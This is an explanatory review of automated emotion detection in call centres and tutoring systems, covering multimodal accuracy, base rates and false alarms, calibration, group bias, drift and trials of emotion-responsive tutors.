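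Adding audio to a transcript can make a large model less accurate. In *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models*, Jing and Laban (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-audio the transcript alone and then the transcript with the recording. On scripted sentences written to express a single emotion, the recording raised accuracy from 81% to 91%. On dialogue from *Friends*, it lowered accuracy from 61% to 54%. Both tests used a detailed prompt that explained what to do when words and voice conflicted. With a minimal prompt, the changes were smaller but in the same directions. Another model, GLM-4-Voice, changed more than a third of its answers on the scripted sentences when it received the recording, but did not become more accurate.

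Jing and Laban also measured the mismatch between words and voice as the distance between the ratings of each for valence, arousal and dominance (how much in control the person seems). The word ratings came from a dictionary and the voice ratings from a speech network. When GPT-audio received the sound, each standard deviation of mismatch raised the odds of an error by 15% to 25% in all three of their datasets, including one of spontaneous speech. On the *Friends* dialogue and the spontaneous speech, the two other models they tested showed no clear effect.

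This result is disappointing because a second channel should help most when a caller's words are polite but their voice is strained. The information needed to recognise emotion in such cases does seem to be available, at least in scripted speech. Simple classifiers that Jing and Laban trained on the six ratings were more accurate when words and voice disagreed, because the disagreement helped to separate the emotions. But these classifiers had learned from labelled examples, while the large models had only a prompt. A call centre with labelled calls may therefore do better to train a small model to combine the channels than to prompt a large one.

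### A month in a call centre

Voice and words are not the only signals a call centre can combine. Lee, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Behind the Smile of Emotion Workers*, tried to detect stress in agents without using any call audio. In the summer of 2023 they followed 18 agents for a month in the call centre of a South Korean city government. They collected:

- the call log, including the length of each call, whether the agent had classed it as a complaint, and the length of the agent's notes;
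- heart rate and steps from a Fitbit wristband;
- movement of the desk, mostly from typing, recorded by a tablet beside the keyboard;
- carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity at each desk;
- the agents' own reports of their sleep, their mood before work, and what they ate and drank.

After each call, the agents rated their stress from 1 to 5. Lee and colleagues counted a call as stressful if its rating was above that agent's average, which applied to about a third of calls. They dropped three agents whose ratings seemed unreliable, leaving 15 agents and 7,442 calls. They trained models on calls from 14 agents and tested them on calls from the remaining one, repeating this for each agent.

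| Signals | AUC for stressful calls |
|---|---|
| Call log only | 0.698 |
| All the automatic signals, including the log | 0.689 |
| All the automatic signals except the log | 0.662 |

Adding data from the wristband and desk sensors to the log did not improve the result, and neither did adding reports of sleep, mood and food. Interviews with the agents suggest why the log was informative. Calls were stressful when a problem stayed unresolved, when the caller didn't understand the answer, or when the caller wanted a lot of sympathy, all of which make calls and notes longer.

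In NYU Tandon's article about the study, *Your Call Center Rep Is Emotionally Exhausted*, the co-author Vedant Das Swain says that the log reveals "more about how someone is feeling than a wearable ever could", which is a stronger claim than the data support. The researchers never tested the Fitbit wristband by itself, and it recorded heart rate variability, an important sign of stress, only during sleep. The model without the log scored only 0.036 lower, while scores for individual agents varied by about 0.08. The agents also supplied part of the log themselves, and an agent who has just had an upsetting call may be more likely to class it as a complaint.

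Using the log alone, the model detected about half of the stressful calls, and about half of its alarms were correct. That might be accurate enough to suggest a short break, but it is a weak basis for judging anyone.

Lee and colleagues also trained a personal model on each agent's history. On average, the personal models outperformed the general model once they had about 330 of the agent's calls, or roughly 14 working days of usable records. Even then, five of the 15 personal models did no better than the general one. The researchers suggest starting with the general model and switching to a personal one only when tests on that agent show an improvement.

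Personal models can help because stress looks different in different people. Seven agents told interviewers they moved less during a stressful call, while five described more active responses, such as sighing or drinking water. Stress could therefore show up on the same desk sensor as stillness in one agent and movement in another. Some personal models also relied on changes in humidity or temperature, whose link to stress is harder to explain and may be a coincidence in a small dataset.

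The study does not show that logs are better than voices. Many callers had refused to be recorded, and the researchers left out the recordings that existed. The centre's rules also prohibited noise sensors, and agents had worried about their privacy.

In *Hide-and-seek*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2024) used voices from simulated calls between 31 working agents and professional actors who played neutral, shouting or swearing customers. A model that used only the customer's voice identified the emotionally demanding calls with 88% accuracy. One that used only the agent's voice reached 65%, and adding the agent's voice to other signals did not help. Agents have to sound courteous whatever they feel, so their voices may reveal little. The researchers defined a demanding call by how the actor behaved, so the customer-voice model mostly had to recognise shouting and swearing. Models predicting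 the agents' own reports of their effort did worse.

### What schools and call centres can combine

| Place | Signal | When it is available | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| School | Tutor log | Almost always | What the student was doing |
| School | Webcam | About two-thirds of the time in the physics class | Smiles, movement and attention |
| School | Messages to a chat tutor | When the student writes | Complaints and questions in the student's own words |
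| Call centre | Caller's voice | While the caller speaks | Mostly arousal |
| Call centre | Transcript | When the caller says more than a word or two | Mostly valence |
| Call centre | Call log | Every call, though some entries come only at the end | Length, topic and complaints |
| Call centre | Agent's voice | Every call | Little about what the agent feels |

A school's two main signals are the log and the webcam. Poor light doesn't affect the log and an unusual exercise doesn't affect the camera, so the independence assumption is more plausible for them than for voice and words. The log could also fill in when the camera loses the face, though in the physics game the log-based detectors' estimates would have been little better than guesses. The log is more useful for interpreting an ambiguous face. For example, a student who scowls and then answers correctly was probably concentrating.

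Call centre recordings already contain two signals, so combining them takes little extra effort. But a bad phone connection can spoil both at once. A call log doesn't depend on sound quality, which makes it a good third signal for reviewing calls afterwards. It is less useful during a call, when the final length is unknown and the agent has not yet written the notes.

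## How often the estimates are wrong, and for whom

Combining signals may add a few points to a detector's accuracy, but its performance can change far more between a test set and ordinary use. Developers usually overrepresent rare emotions in their test sets, because a test with only three angry callers would give a very imprecise estimate of recall. In ordinary use, most callers are not angry and most students are not confused, so a detector that did well on the test can still produce mostly false alarms.

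### The same detector on a test set and on a phone line

Suppose a call centre takes 10,000 calls and 1% of the callers are clearly angry, slightly more than Gangopadhyay and Mehrabani found in a random sample of customer calls. Its detector flags 80% of the angry callers (its recall) and 10% of the callers who are not angry (its false-alarm rate).

- Of the 100 angry callers, it flags 80.
- Of the other 9,900, it flags 990.
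- Its precision is 80 / 1,070, or 7.5%.

On a test set with 5,000 angry and 5,000 other callers, the same detector would flag 4,000 of the first group and 500 of the second, a precision of 89%. Nothing about the detector has changed except who is calling. The general formula is

precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

| Share of callers who are angry | Alarms in 10,000 calls | Alarms that are right |
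|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 | 89% |
| 10% | 1,700 | 47% |
| 1% | 1,070 | 7.5% |
| 0.1% | 1,007 | 0.8% |

When anger is rare, the false-alarm rate matters much more than recall. If 1% of callers are angry and the false-alarm rate is 10%, catching every angry caller would raise the share of correct alarms to only 9%. To make half the alarms correct, the developers would have to cut the false-alarm rate to 0.8%.

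Published detectors are some way from that. On the most realistic of Gangopadhyay and Mehrabani's test sets, their small model Aero caught 49% of the negative utterances and wrongly flagged 14% of the others. If 1% of utterances were negative, about 3% of its alarms would be correct. For the simpler detector that measures only arousal, the figure would be about 5%. Both figures may be slightly too low, because in many of the test calls the automated agent had misunderstood the caller, and ordinary calls may cause fewer false alarms.

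The 1,070 flagged calls would include 80 angry callers, a precision of 7.5%, while 1,070 randomly chosen calls would include about 11. The detector is therefore a reasonable way for a supervisor to choose which calls to review, but a flag by itself is very weak evidence that a caller was angry.

The same drop appears in real recordings. Michael and colleagues chose equal numbers of frustrated and other turns from six of their 30 patient calls, but kept every turn they could label from the other 24. Their counts for one-word replies imply that when Gemini 2.5 Pro was told to listen for tone, 13 of its 23 alarms were correct on the six balanced calls (57%), compared with about 10 of 77 on the other 24 (13%). Its precision fell even though it wrongly flagged a smaller share of the calm replies in the second group. The comparison is imperfect because three people labelled the six calls and only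 one labelled the 24.

A detector can also become more accurate without getting better at detecting rare emotions. Tzeng and colleagues compared three ways of compensating for rare emotions when training a detector on podcasts. Two of them produced the same macro-F1, 0.34, but accuracies of 49% and 59%. A buyer who saw only the accuracy would think the second detector was much better.

### Ten turns in a call

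Many detectors score each turn separately, so a longer call gives them more chances to be wrong. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of calm turns and its errors are independent, it has a 9.6% chance (1 − 0.99^10) of flagging at least one turn in a calm ten-turn call. A 1% false-alarm rate per turn is therefore about as bad for the whole call as the 10% rate in the earlier example.

This calculation assumes the errors are independent. If the detector keeps reacting to the same loud voice, it will flag fewer calls overall but flag the loud callers repeatedly.

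False-alarm rates for short replies are much higher than 1%. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly flagged frustration in 77 of the 278 one-word replies that Michael and colleagues' annotators judged not to be frustrated. At that rate, a calm patient who gave three one-word answers would have a 62% chance of at least one false alarm.

A call centre could reduce false alarms by acting only when the detector flags at least two turns in the same call. With a false-alarm rate of 1% per turn, this would reduce false alarms from 9.6% to 0.4% of calm ten-turn calls. But it would nearly always miss a caller who snaps once and then goes quiet.

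### Thresholds, calibration and the cost of each error

The best threshold for acting on a score depends on how much each kind of error costs. If p is the probability that the person really is angry or frustrated, acting is worthwhile when p times the cost of a miss is greater than (1 − p) times the cost of acting needlessly. This gives

threshold = cost of acting needlessly / (cost of acting needlessly + cost of a miss)

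The costs in this table are invented, but they show how far apart the thresholds can be.

| Action | Cost of acting needlessly | Cost of a miss | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer a student a hint | 1 | 4 | 0.20 |
| Transfer a caller to a person | 1 | 9 | 0.10 |
| Cut an agent's pay | 19 | 1 | 0.95 |

Gangopadhyay and Mehrabani put recall first because an angry caller whom nobody notices may leave with the problem unsolved. An unneeded transfer takes only a few minutes of an employee's time. In the 24 unbalanced calls, two Gemini 2.5 models that read only the transcript both missed 42 of the 65 frustrated turns on all three attempts. With audio and an instruction to listen for tone, that number fell to 15. A company that reviews only flagged calls would never hear the missed turns.

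The priorities are reversed when a score counts against an agent, since a wrong score can cut the pay of someone who did nothing wrong. *Automated Emotion Recognition in the Workplace* (Boyd and Andalibi, 2023) quotes a patent that nevertheless suggests using measures such as anger and stress for "laying-off underperforming employees".

It is also doubtful that anyone could confirm a probability of 0.95 for an agent. In *End-to-End Speech Emotion Recognition* (Deschamps-Berger, Lamel and Devillers, 2021), two people labelled the emotions of callers and agents in French emergency calls. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.61 for callers but only 0.35 for agents, whose job requires them to stay calm. Listeners who disagree that often can't check whether a detector is right 95% of the time.

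The threshold formula works only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that about 70% of moments scored 0.7 are real cases. Detectors trained on balanced examples usually give scores that are much too high for ordinary use. A developer can correct them by converting each score to odds and adjusting for the new base rate. For example, a score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1. Moving from a base rate of 50% to 1% divides the odds by 99, leaving 9 to 99, or a probability of about 8%.

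This correction assumes that angry callers sound the same in the training data as in real calls. It also requires the true base rate, which takes a lot of labelling to measure. If people labelled 1,000 random calls and found ten angry callers, the true rate could plausibly be from 0.5% to 1.8%. The corrected probability for a score of 0.9 would then be between about 4% and 14%.

### Errors that average out and errors that do not

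Some errors are random. A cough, a bad line or an odd choice of word can trigger a false alarm for anyone. Others are systematic, because the detector reacts to something that stays the same across a person's calls, such as their accent.

In a hypothetical call centre, two agents each take 200 calls and never sound irritated to a fair listener. The detector's false-alarm rate is 10% for the first agent and, because of her accent, 15% for the second. It will flag about 20 of the first agent's calls and about 30 of the second's. Chance still matters with 200 calls, since the first agent's count could easily be anywhere from 12 to 28.

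Over 2,000 calls, chance matters much less. The first agent's rate would almost certainly be between 8.7% and 11.3%, and the second agent's would be close to 15%. A manager who waited for more data would therefore become more confident that the second agent was worse, even though the software caused the whole difference.

The overall error rate could hide this problem. If one agent in ten had the second agent's accent, the false-alarm rate for the whole call centre would be 10.5%, barely above 10%. To find the difference, the company would have to compare false-alarm rates between groups of agents, using calls that people had judged calm. The comparison would still miss the problem if those people also heard the accent as irritation.

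The 15% is an assumption. None of the studies below measured how an accent changes emotion scores in a call centre, and most of the evidence on differences between groups comes from other kinds of speech and text.

| Difference | Closest evidence | Measured in classrooms or customer calls? |
|---|---|---|
| Urban, suburban and rural students | Log-based detectors in ASSISTments | Yes, in classrooms |
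| Gender | Speech models tested on actors and podcasts | No |
| Race and dialect | Text models tested on tweets | No |
| Accent and language | Mostly speech transcription, and one small experiment on acted emotion | No |
| Age | Speech transcription and the same small experiment | No |
| Disability | Speech transcription | No |
| Neurodivergence | No error rates in these studies | No |

### Students in different schools

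*Population validity for educational data mining models* (Ocumpaugh, Baker and colleagues, 2014) compared classroom affect detectors for urban, suburban and rural students. Detectors trained on all three groups worked better across these groups than detectors trained on one, but still did not work equally well for everyone. Detectors transferred better between urban and suburban students than to or from rural students.

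A later test found smaller and less consistent differences. In *Using Past Data to Warm Start Active Machine Learning*, Karumbaiah, Lan and colleagues (2021) trained detectors of concentration on ASSISTments logs from one urban school and three suburban ones. They left out three rural schools because of problems with the data.

| Training data | AUC for suburban students | AUC for urban students |
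|---|---|---|
| Suburban | 0.628 | 0.663 |
| Urban | 0.583 | 0.657 |
| Both | 0.652 | 0.638 |

The detector trained on urban students did noticeably worse on suburban students, but the one trained on suburban students did as well on urban students as the urban detector did. The researchers suggest that the suburban data were more varied because they came from three schools. Even the best detector was much closer to guessing than to perfect.

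Schools of the same type also differed. In another experiment, Karumbaiah and colleagues began training with 68 observations from one suburban school and then added observations from a second. With one starting school, two of the three methods eventually matched a detector trained entirely at the second school, but with another, the detector ended up worse than guessing. Knowing that a school is suburban is evidently not enough to predict whether a detector will transfer, though with only 68 observations, chance may have played a part.

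The base rates differed even more than the AUCs. Observers judged that students were concentrating in 94% of the suburban observations and 56% of the urban ones. Suppose a detector catches 70% of the students who are not concentrating and wrongly flags 30% of those who are. About 13% of its alarms would be right in the suburban schools and 65% in the urban one. Teachers in the suburban schools would soon learn to ignore the detector, though it might help those in the urban school.

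The largest study, by Jensen, Hutt and D'Mello (2019), is more reassuring. It used data from 69,174 students on an online mathematics platform, grouped by demographic features and by how they used the platform. Models trained on one group worked about as well on the others, and training a separate model for each group gave only a small advantage. But predictions from this platform's logs had an average correlation of only 0.25 with students' own reports, and a detector that is weak for everyone has little accuracy to lose when applied to a new group.

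A school that doubts whether a detector will work for its students could collect some labels of its own. Karumbaiah and colleagues describe a 2019 study by Yang and others in which software chose the most informative observation to label next. The detector became useful after about 70 labelled observations, which would take around 20 minutes to collect in a classroom.

School location may also be a proxy for other differences, such as income, ethnicity, teaching style or how often a class uses the software, and these studies do not separate them. Boyd and Andalibi cite evidence of racial bias in systems that read facial expressions, which is relevant to schools that use webcams, but that evidence does not come from classrooms.

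### Callers and agents with different voices

The strongest evidence on dialect comes from text. Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, studied tweets from Los Angeles and measured how many features of African American Vernacular English each contained, such as leaving out "is" in "she a nurse". They then collected emotion labels for 875 tweets. For those with many of these features, they used only labels from African American annotators fluent in the dialect.

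SpanEmo, a popular text model, wrongly detected anger in 25% of the tweets with few dialect features and 60% of those with many. GPT-4o mini had a much lower false-alarm rate overall, but its rate was 2.8 times as high for the dialect tweets, and it missed joy four times as often in those tweets. Both the models and the annotators who did not speak the dialect reacted more strongly than the fluent annotators to features that involve swearing.

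The fluent annotators reported more emotion than the other annotators, except for disgust in the dialect tweets, so the models' false alarms don't seem to result from fluent annotators being slower to see anger. There are still reasons for caution, since only one or two people labelled each dialect tweet. The researchers also counted an emotion as present when its score reached just 0.05, which probably inflated SpanEmo's false alarms for both groups.

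Call-centre software that scores transcripts could make the same mistake with callers or agents who speak this dialect, and its transcripts of their speech would also be less accurate. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (Lin, Tsai and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 400 studies, reports higher transcription error rates for speakers of African American English, for people with some regional and foreign accents, and for people who stutter or have other speech disorders. It is unclear how much these errors affect emotion scores. A detector that also uses the sound might correct some of them, or it might misread the accent as well.

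Speech emotion models can have similar overall scores for men and women but large gaps on particular emotions. In *Emo-bias*, Lin, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained 96 models on six datasets. On average, the models did only slightly better for women. But on Mandarin podcasts, the F1 score for happiness was about 29 points higher for women, and the score for neutral speech was about 25 points higher for men. On English podcasts, the largest gap was for anger, which the models recognised better in women.

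The gaps depended mostly on the training data. They tended to be larger for emotions that one sex expressed more often in the recordings, with correlations of 0.35 to 1.00 for acted speech and 0.22 to 0.62 for podcasts. If most of the happy voices in the training data are women's, a model may learn to treat a woman's voice as a sign of happiness. But F1 includes precision, so it also rises when an emotion is more common in the test data, and some of the gap would appear even if the model had the same recall and false-alarm rate for both sexes.

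Adding a transcript may not narrow the gap between men and women. *ERM-MinMaxGAP* (2026) compared speech models in several languages and found that using both sound and text often raised accuracy, but that the gap narrowed for some models and widened for others. Phone lines could also affect men and women differently, because the codecs that compress speech for them degrade women's voices more than men's, according to Lin, Tsai and colleagues. Michael and colleagues found that a simulated phone line had little effect on average accuracy, but the average can stay about the same when accuracy rises for one sex and falls for the other.

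The evidence on age is mixed. *CO-VADA* (2025) summarises research showing that speech recognisers make more mistakes with the voices of children and elderly people. Borre, Wold and colleagues (2025), in *How to Explore Biases in Speech Emotion AI with Users?*, found no significant difference in emotion recognition between teenagers and adults over 55, or between Danish and English. They had only 12 people in each age group, all expressing emotions on request, so they could have missed a small or moderate difference.

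Some disabilities can cause errors before the emotion detector runs. Software that divides a call into turns often assumes that a pause means the speaker has finished. Lin, Tsai and colleagues point out that it may cut off someone who pauses for cognitive reasons. The detector would then receive only part of the sentence, and the caller might have to repeat it. Many detectors treat repetition as a sign of frustration.

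Neurodivergent people have reason to worry too, although none of these researchers measured error rates for them. An autistic student might look away from the screen to concentrate, which software could mistake for inattention, and an autistic agent might speak in an even tone that software trained on other voices scores as cold. To find out whether these errors occur, a school or employer would have to test the software with neurodivergent students or staff.

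### New recordings and later months

A detector's accuracy usually falls on real calls, even if it works on several public datasets, which researchers often take as evidence that it is robust. In a 2021 study, Deschamps-Berger and colleagues trained and tested the same kind of network on acted American dialogues and on real French emergency calls. With four emotions, its balanced accuracy was 63.0% for the actors and 45.6% for the callers. Part of this gap comes from the choice of emotions, since the actors' set included sadness where the callers' set included fear. When the researchers used only anger and neutral speech, the accuracies were much closer, at 81.1% and 76.9%.

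The result for callers is probably better than a system would achieve in ordinary use. Almost 80% of the callers' segments were neutral, so the researchers left out 322 callers who sounded neutral throughout to reduce the imbalance. A live system would have to score such callers too, and any alarm it raised for them would be false.

Michael and colleagues found a similar gap. All three models they tested on both kinds of speech did worse on patients' calls than on actors' speech, by an average of 8 points, even after the researchers matched turn lengths. The uncertainty around that average is wide, from about 1 to 16 points.

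Accuracy can also differ between calls from the same service. Michael and colleagues trained a classifier on the 30 patient calls, always testing it on patients left out of its training data. Its balanced accuracy was 76% on the original six calls but 63% on the 24 added ones, although both groups came from the same automated agent and the same kind of eye clinic. The labelling and the share of frustrated turns also differed between the groups, so the researchers can't say how much of the drop came from harder calls. A model that received only the number of words in each turn scored about 57% on all 30 calls.

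A model that treats men and women equally on one dataset may also not do so on another. *Is It Still Fair?* (2025) reports results for several methods of transferring speech emotion models between datasets. The gap between men and women in the score for anger ranged from less than 1 point to about 16. Women had the higher score in five of the eight comparisons and men in the other three. A company could therefore find a large difference in its own calls even after checking that its supplier's detector treats both sexes equally.

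Performance can also change over time, which engineers call drift. Customers start using new words for new products, and a service failure can make anger ten times as common for a week. In the example of 10,000 calls, that much anger would raise precision from 7.5% to 47%, so a threshold that suited a quiet month would be far too cautious. Gangopadhyay and Mehrabani list drift among the problems their work does not cover, and plan to monitor their system once it is in use.

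The software also changes, and Google is scheduled to retire the two Gemini 2.5 models that Michael and colleagues tested. On transcripts, the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 67.4%, about the same as Gemini 2.5 Flash at 66.6%. But when the models were given the audio and told to listen for tone, 2.5 Pro caught 23 of the 39 frustrated one-word replies, 2.5 Flash nine and 3.8 Flash four. A company that tested the new model only on transcripts would not notice the drop.

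A company can detect this kind of change by keeping a set of labelled calls and rerunning the detector on them whenever the supplier updates the model. This will not detect changes in the callers, so people also need to label a fresh random sample from time to time. That sample has to include calls that the detector did not flag, because any cases it missed will be among them.

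## How tutors respond to the estimate, and whether students learn more

When a detector estimates that a student is probably frustrated, the tutoring program still has to choose a response. It can:

- encourage her, for example by remarking that the topic is hard for most people;
- change the task to an easier, harder or different one;
- help with the current task through a hint, an explanation or a follow-up question;
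- change its manner, if it has an animated tutor with a face and voice;
- alert the teacher;
- do nothing and let her work it out.

Knowing which emotion a student feels is often not enough for a tutor to choose a response. *I Feel Your Pain*, a review by D'Mello, Blanchard and colleagues of tutors that respond to emotion, summarises a theory of boredom by the psychologist Reinhard Pekrun. The theory predicts that students get bored when work seems pointless, is too easy or is too hard. Explaining why mathematics matters addresses only the first cause. It can even backfire, since Durik and Harackiewicz found in 2007 that students with low competence valued the material less after hearing how relevant it was to their lives, apparently because the message felt threatening.

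### When confusion helps

Confusion poses a different problem, because removing it may prevent learning. The review describes two experiments, with 63 and 76 learners, that deliberately caused confusion. They used a game that teaches scientific methods through conversations between the learner and two animated characters, a tutor and a fellow student. The three discussed a study with a flawed design. In some conversations, one or both characters gave false information so that they contradicted each other, and the learner had to say who was right.

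The contradictions made learners more confused. Learners who became confused scored substantially higher on multiple-choice questions and on questions that applied the ideas to new cases, while the contradictions made no difference to what the other learners learned. The researchers controlled who encountered a contradiction but not who became confused by it, so the confused learners may simply have been paying more attention. D'Mello and colleagues attribute the gains to the thinking that resolves the confusion, not to the feeling.

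Evidence from ordinary use of teaching software is much less clear-cut. *How does Students' Affect in Virtual Learning Relate to Their Outcomes?* (Karumbaiah, Baker and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 39 studies that compared students' emotional states with an outside measure such as a test, an exam or college enrolment.

| State | Studies | Better outcomes | No clear relationship | Worse outcomes | Mixed within the study |
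|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 26 | 11 | 7 | 0 | 8 |
| Confusion | 20 | 5 | 7 | 2 | 6 |
| Frustration | 20 | 1 | 13 | 2 | 4 |

The 22 studies that covered boredom also had mixed results. The results for frustration lean towards less learning, but most studies found no clear relationship, perhaps because many were small and frustration is rare. All these results are correlations, so they don't show that frustration or boredom harms learning. Students who know little may be both more frustrated and worse at the test.

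How long confusion lasts seems to explain part of the disagreement about it. Karumbaiah and colleagues describe a study by Lee and others that split students' work into 20-second clips. Confusion counted as resolved if at least two clips without it followed, and as prolonged if it continued for at least three clips. Resolved confusion was associated with more learning and prolonged confusion with less.

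This suggests that a tutor should wait for about a minute before stepping in. Waiting would also cut false alarms. If its errors were independent, a detector that wrongly flags 10% of calm clips would flag three in a row only 0.1% of the time. But if it caught 60% of confused clips, it would flag all three clips of a real episode only 22% of the time, so most students with prolonged confusion would get no help. Requiring only two flags in three clips would reach more of these students but raise more false alarms.

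### The AutoTutor trial

The best-known trial of a tutor that responds to emotion used the conversational program AutoTutor. *A Motivationally Supportive Affect-Sensitive AutoTutor* (D'Mello, Lehman and Graesser, 2011) reports that in five earlier studies, students using AutoTutor were engaged in 24% of observations, bored in 18%, confused in 17% and frustrated in 13%. Delight and surprise were rare. The researchers therefore built a version that responds to boredom, confusion and frustration.

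Before each reply, the program takes into account the emotion it has just estimated, its confidence in that estimate, the previous emotion, the student's ability so far, and the quality of her last answer. A set of rules turns these into a reply with three parts.

1. The animated tutor gives feedback on the answer with a matching expression, such as a smile and nod or a slight frown.
2. It makes a remark about the emotion, in a suitable tone of voice. The remark blames the material or the tutor, never the student. A confused student might hear, "Some of this material can be confusing."
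3. It makes its next teaching move, such as a hint or a question.

The third part depends on what the student seems to know, not on her emotion. The teaching was therefore the same in both versions, and the trial tested encouragement.

The researchers randomly assigned 84 learners to the responsive tutor or the regular one. Everyone took a test on computer literacy, had two 30-minute sessions on different topics with the same version of the tutor, and took another test. The questions required reasoning rather than recall. The measure was the share of the possible improvement that each learner achieved:

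proportional gain = (score after − score before) / (1 − score before)

A learner who went from 40% to 70% would have a gain of 0.30 / 0.60 = 0.5. The researchers then split the learners at the median score on the first test.

| Learners | First session | Second session |
|---|---|---|
| Less prior knowledge | No advantage for the responsive tutor | Responsive tutor better, by 0.71 standard deviations |
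| More prior knowledge | Responsive tutor worse | No advantage for the responsive tutor |

A difference of 0.71 standard deviations is large for education. If the scores were normally distributed, the average learner in the better group would have outscored about 76% of the other group. The less knowledgeable learners who used the responsive tutor also did better on related topics the sessions had not covered.

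But this is one favourable result out of four, and it comes from about 42 people, roughly 21 per tutor. With groups that small, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1 to 1.3 standard deviations.

The researchers think encouragement annoys people who don't need it and seems premature before anyone has struggled. They suggest starting with the regular tutor and adding support once problems appear. This is sensible, but much of it can be done without an emotion detector, because the program already has the student's test score and a record of how long she has been working.

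The detector's contribution to the gain is also unclear. It chose the right state about half the time, compared with a quarter for random guessing among four states. No group heard the same encouraging remarks at random moments, so the remarks might have worked as well without any detection. In earlier experiments, AutoTutor without emotion detection had already improved learning by an average of 0.8 standard deviations, though the size of the gain depended on the comparison.

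### Which trials measured learning

A trial of the UNC-ITSPOKE physics tutor included the missing control group. Students spoke their answers, and the program looked for uncertainty in their voices and words. When an answer was correct but sounded uncertain, the program added questions or a fuller explanation. Forbes-Riley and Litman randomly assigned 72 learners to this version, one that ignored uncertainty, or one that gave the same extra teaching at random points. The first group learned slightly more, but the difference was not statistically significant. According to D'Mello and colleagues, the biggest difficulty was that the program often missed uncertainty, so it had fewer chances to help.

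GazeTutor, a biology tutor with an eye tracker, had better results. When a student looked away, it told her to look at the tutor or the picture and repeated what she had missed. In the trial, 48 learners each studied four topics, some with this feature and some without. They scored higher on reasoning questions about the topics they studied with it, but did not report more motivation or engagement. Learners with high scholastic aptitude gained much more from the feature, average learners gained a little, and those with low aptitude did somewhat worse with it. In the AutoTutor trial, by contrast, students with less prior knowledge benefited. Prior knowledge is not the same as aptitude, but a school could not assume from these two trials that such software helps students who are behind.

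The table covers seven trials in which a program responded to its own estimate of the learner's state.

| System | Learners | What it responded to | Effect on learning | Other results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affective AutoTutor | 84 | Boredom, confusion, frustration | Better for one group in one session, worse for another | Learners came to see it as more like a human tutor |
| GazeTutor | 48 | Looking away | Better on reasoning questions | No change in reported motivation |
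| UNC-ITSPOKE | 72 | Uncertainty | No significant difference | None described |
| Agent for Aplusix, a mathematics program | 80 | Number of steps and time taken | No benefit | Learners preferred it |
| Affective learning companion | 61 | Face, posture, skin and mouse pressure | None described | No overall difference in perseverance, frustration or motivation |
| Memory-game tutor | 13 | Tone of voice | None described | Users preferred it |
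| *MathBuddy* | 30 | Text and face | None reported | Higher satisfaction |

Four of the seven studies reported learning results. Two found gains, each with exceptions, and two did not. *MathBuddy* tested participants' knowledge but did not report the scores. The studies of the learning companion and the memory-game tutor reported only how people felt, what they preferred or how long they persisted. The 80 learners in the Aplusix study preferred the responsive version but learned no more from it, so preference is not a reliable measure of learning.

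The learning companion copied children's expressions and postures after a four-second delay and told them that the mind grows stronger with effort, like a muscle. There were no significant differences overall. In further analysis, girls who got both the copying and the encouragement were less frustrated than girls who got only one, but each of those groups had only seven or eight children, so the result could easily be misleading.

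Some methods improved emotions or learning without an emotion detector. In one experiment, 93 people spent 45 minutes studying the US Constitution. One group checked the text for mistakes while pretending to take a test for a copy-editing job at a leading law firm. These learners felt more positive, reported less confusion and frustration, and scored higher on knowledge tests than people who received no instructions of this kind. They also scored higher than people who looked for mistakes without imagining the job. A follow-up with 138 learners again found that the method helped.

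In another experiment, learners heard heartbeats that were supposedly their own while they worked. They did better on difficult questions than learners who heard none, whether the heartbeat was fast or normal. If learning can improve regardless of what the signal contains, a trial needs a comparison group that gets the same responses at random. Otherwise, researchers may credit the detector with an improvement that comes from giving any response at all.

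A much larger trial tests MathSpring, a mathematics program that estimates frustration, anxiety and boredom from students' work. The program responds through animated companions and gives teachers data on each student and class. WestEd's *An Efficacy Study of the MathSpring Personalized Learning System* describes a randomised trial with 64 teachers of grades 5 and 6 in Massachusetts and their classes. The outcome is state test scores, which matter much more to schools than a test taken right after an hour of tutoring. But as WestEd explains, the trial compares classrooms that use MathSpring with others, so it evaluates the whole program. It can't separate the effect of the emotional support from the effects of the practice problems and the teachers' data.

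### Tutors built on language models

Vanacore and colleagues observe that researchers often logged affect detectors' estimates for their own studies but rarely used them to shape teaching. This is probably at least in part because a single estimate was often too unreliable to act on, and because developers had to write rules and phrases by hand for each response, as they did for AutoTutor. A language model removes much of that work, because a developer can add the estimate to its prompt with an instruction about how to respond.

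Vanacore and colleagues suggest combining the estimate with a model of what the student knows. If she has probably mastered a skill and made a slip, the tutor would briefly encourage her and ask her to check her work. If she probably hasn't mastered it, the tutor would ask how she got her answer and might then show a worked example. This could help the tutor respond to boredom, since a bored student who has mastered the topic needs something different from one who is lost.

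*MathBuddy*, published in 2025, uses a simpler rule based on whether the student's emotion is positive, neutral or negative. It challenges a student who seems positive and tries to motivate one who seems negative. For neutral students, the paper describes one response in one place and the other elsewhere. Its text model recognises only boredom, engagement and a neutral state, while its face model recognises emotions such as happiness, anger and sadness. Neither model has a category for confusion or frustration, so the tutor can't tell a confused student from a bored one, though the two need different help.

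Thirty people aged 15 to 55 tried the tutor in two sessions of up to ten minutes, one on geometry and one on probability. The emotional responses were on in one session and off in the other, in random order, and participants did not know which was which. On average, they rated the tutor higher when the responses were on. Their positive facial expressions lasted an average of 1.14 seconds with the responses on and 0.93 seconds with them off, a barely statistically significant difference (p = 0.046). The researchers found no significant difference in negative or neutral expressions, and with three tests, one result this close to the threshold could easily be chance. The emotions in the participants' messages did not differ significantly either.

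Participants took a six-question test before the first session and after the second. The paper reports no scores. The scores would have shown little anyway, because a single test after both sessions mixes the effects of the two versions.

The paper's main result comes from a program trained to judge tutoring, not from students. The program compared replies from Google's LearnLM with reference replies in 327 recorded conversations. It preferred LearnLM's reply 59% of the time without information about emotion and 82% of the time with it. With a longer prompt full of teaching advice, the rate was 46% with or without that information. For a smaller model, adding the emotion without instructions on how to respond to it lowered the rate from 28% to 21% with the short prompt and from 33% to 12% with the long one.

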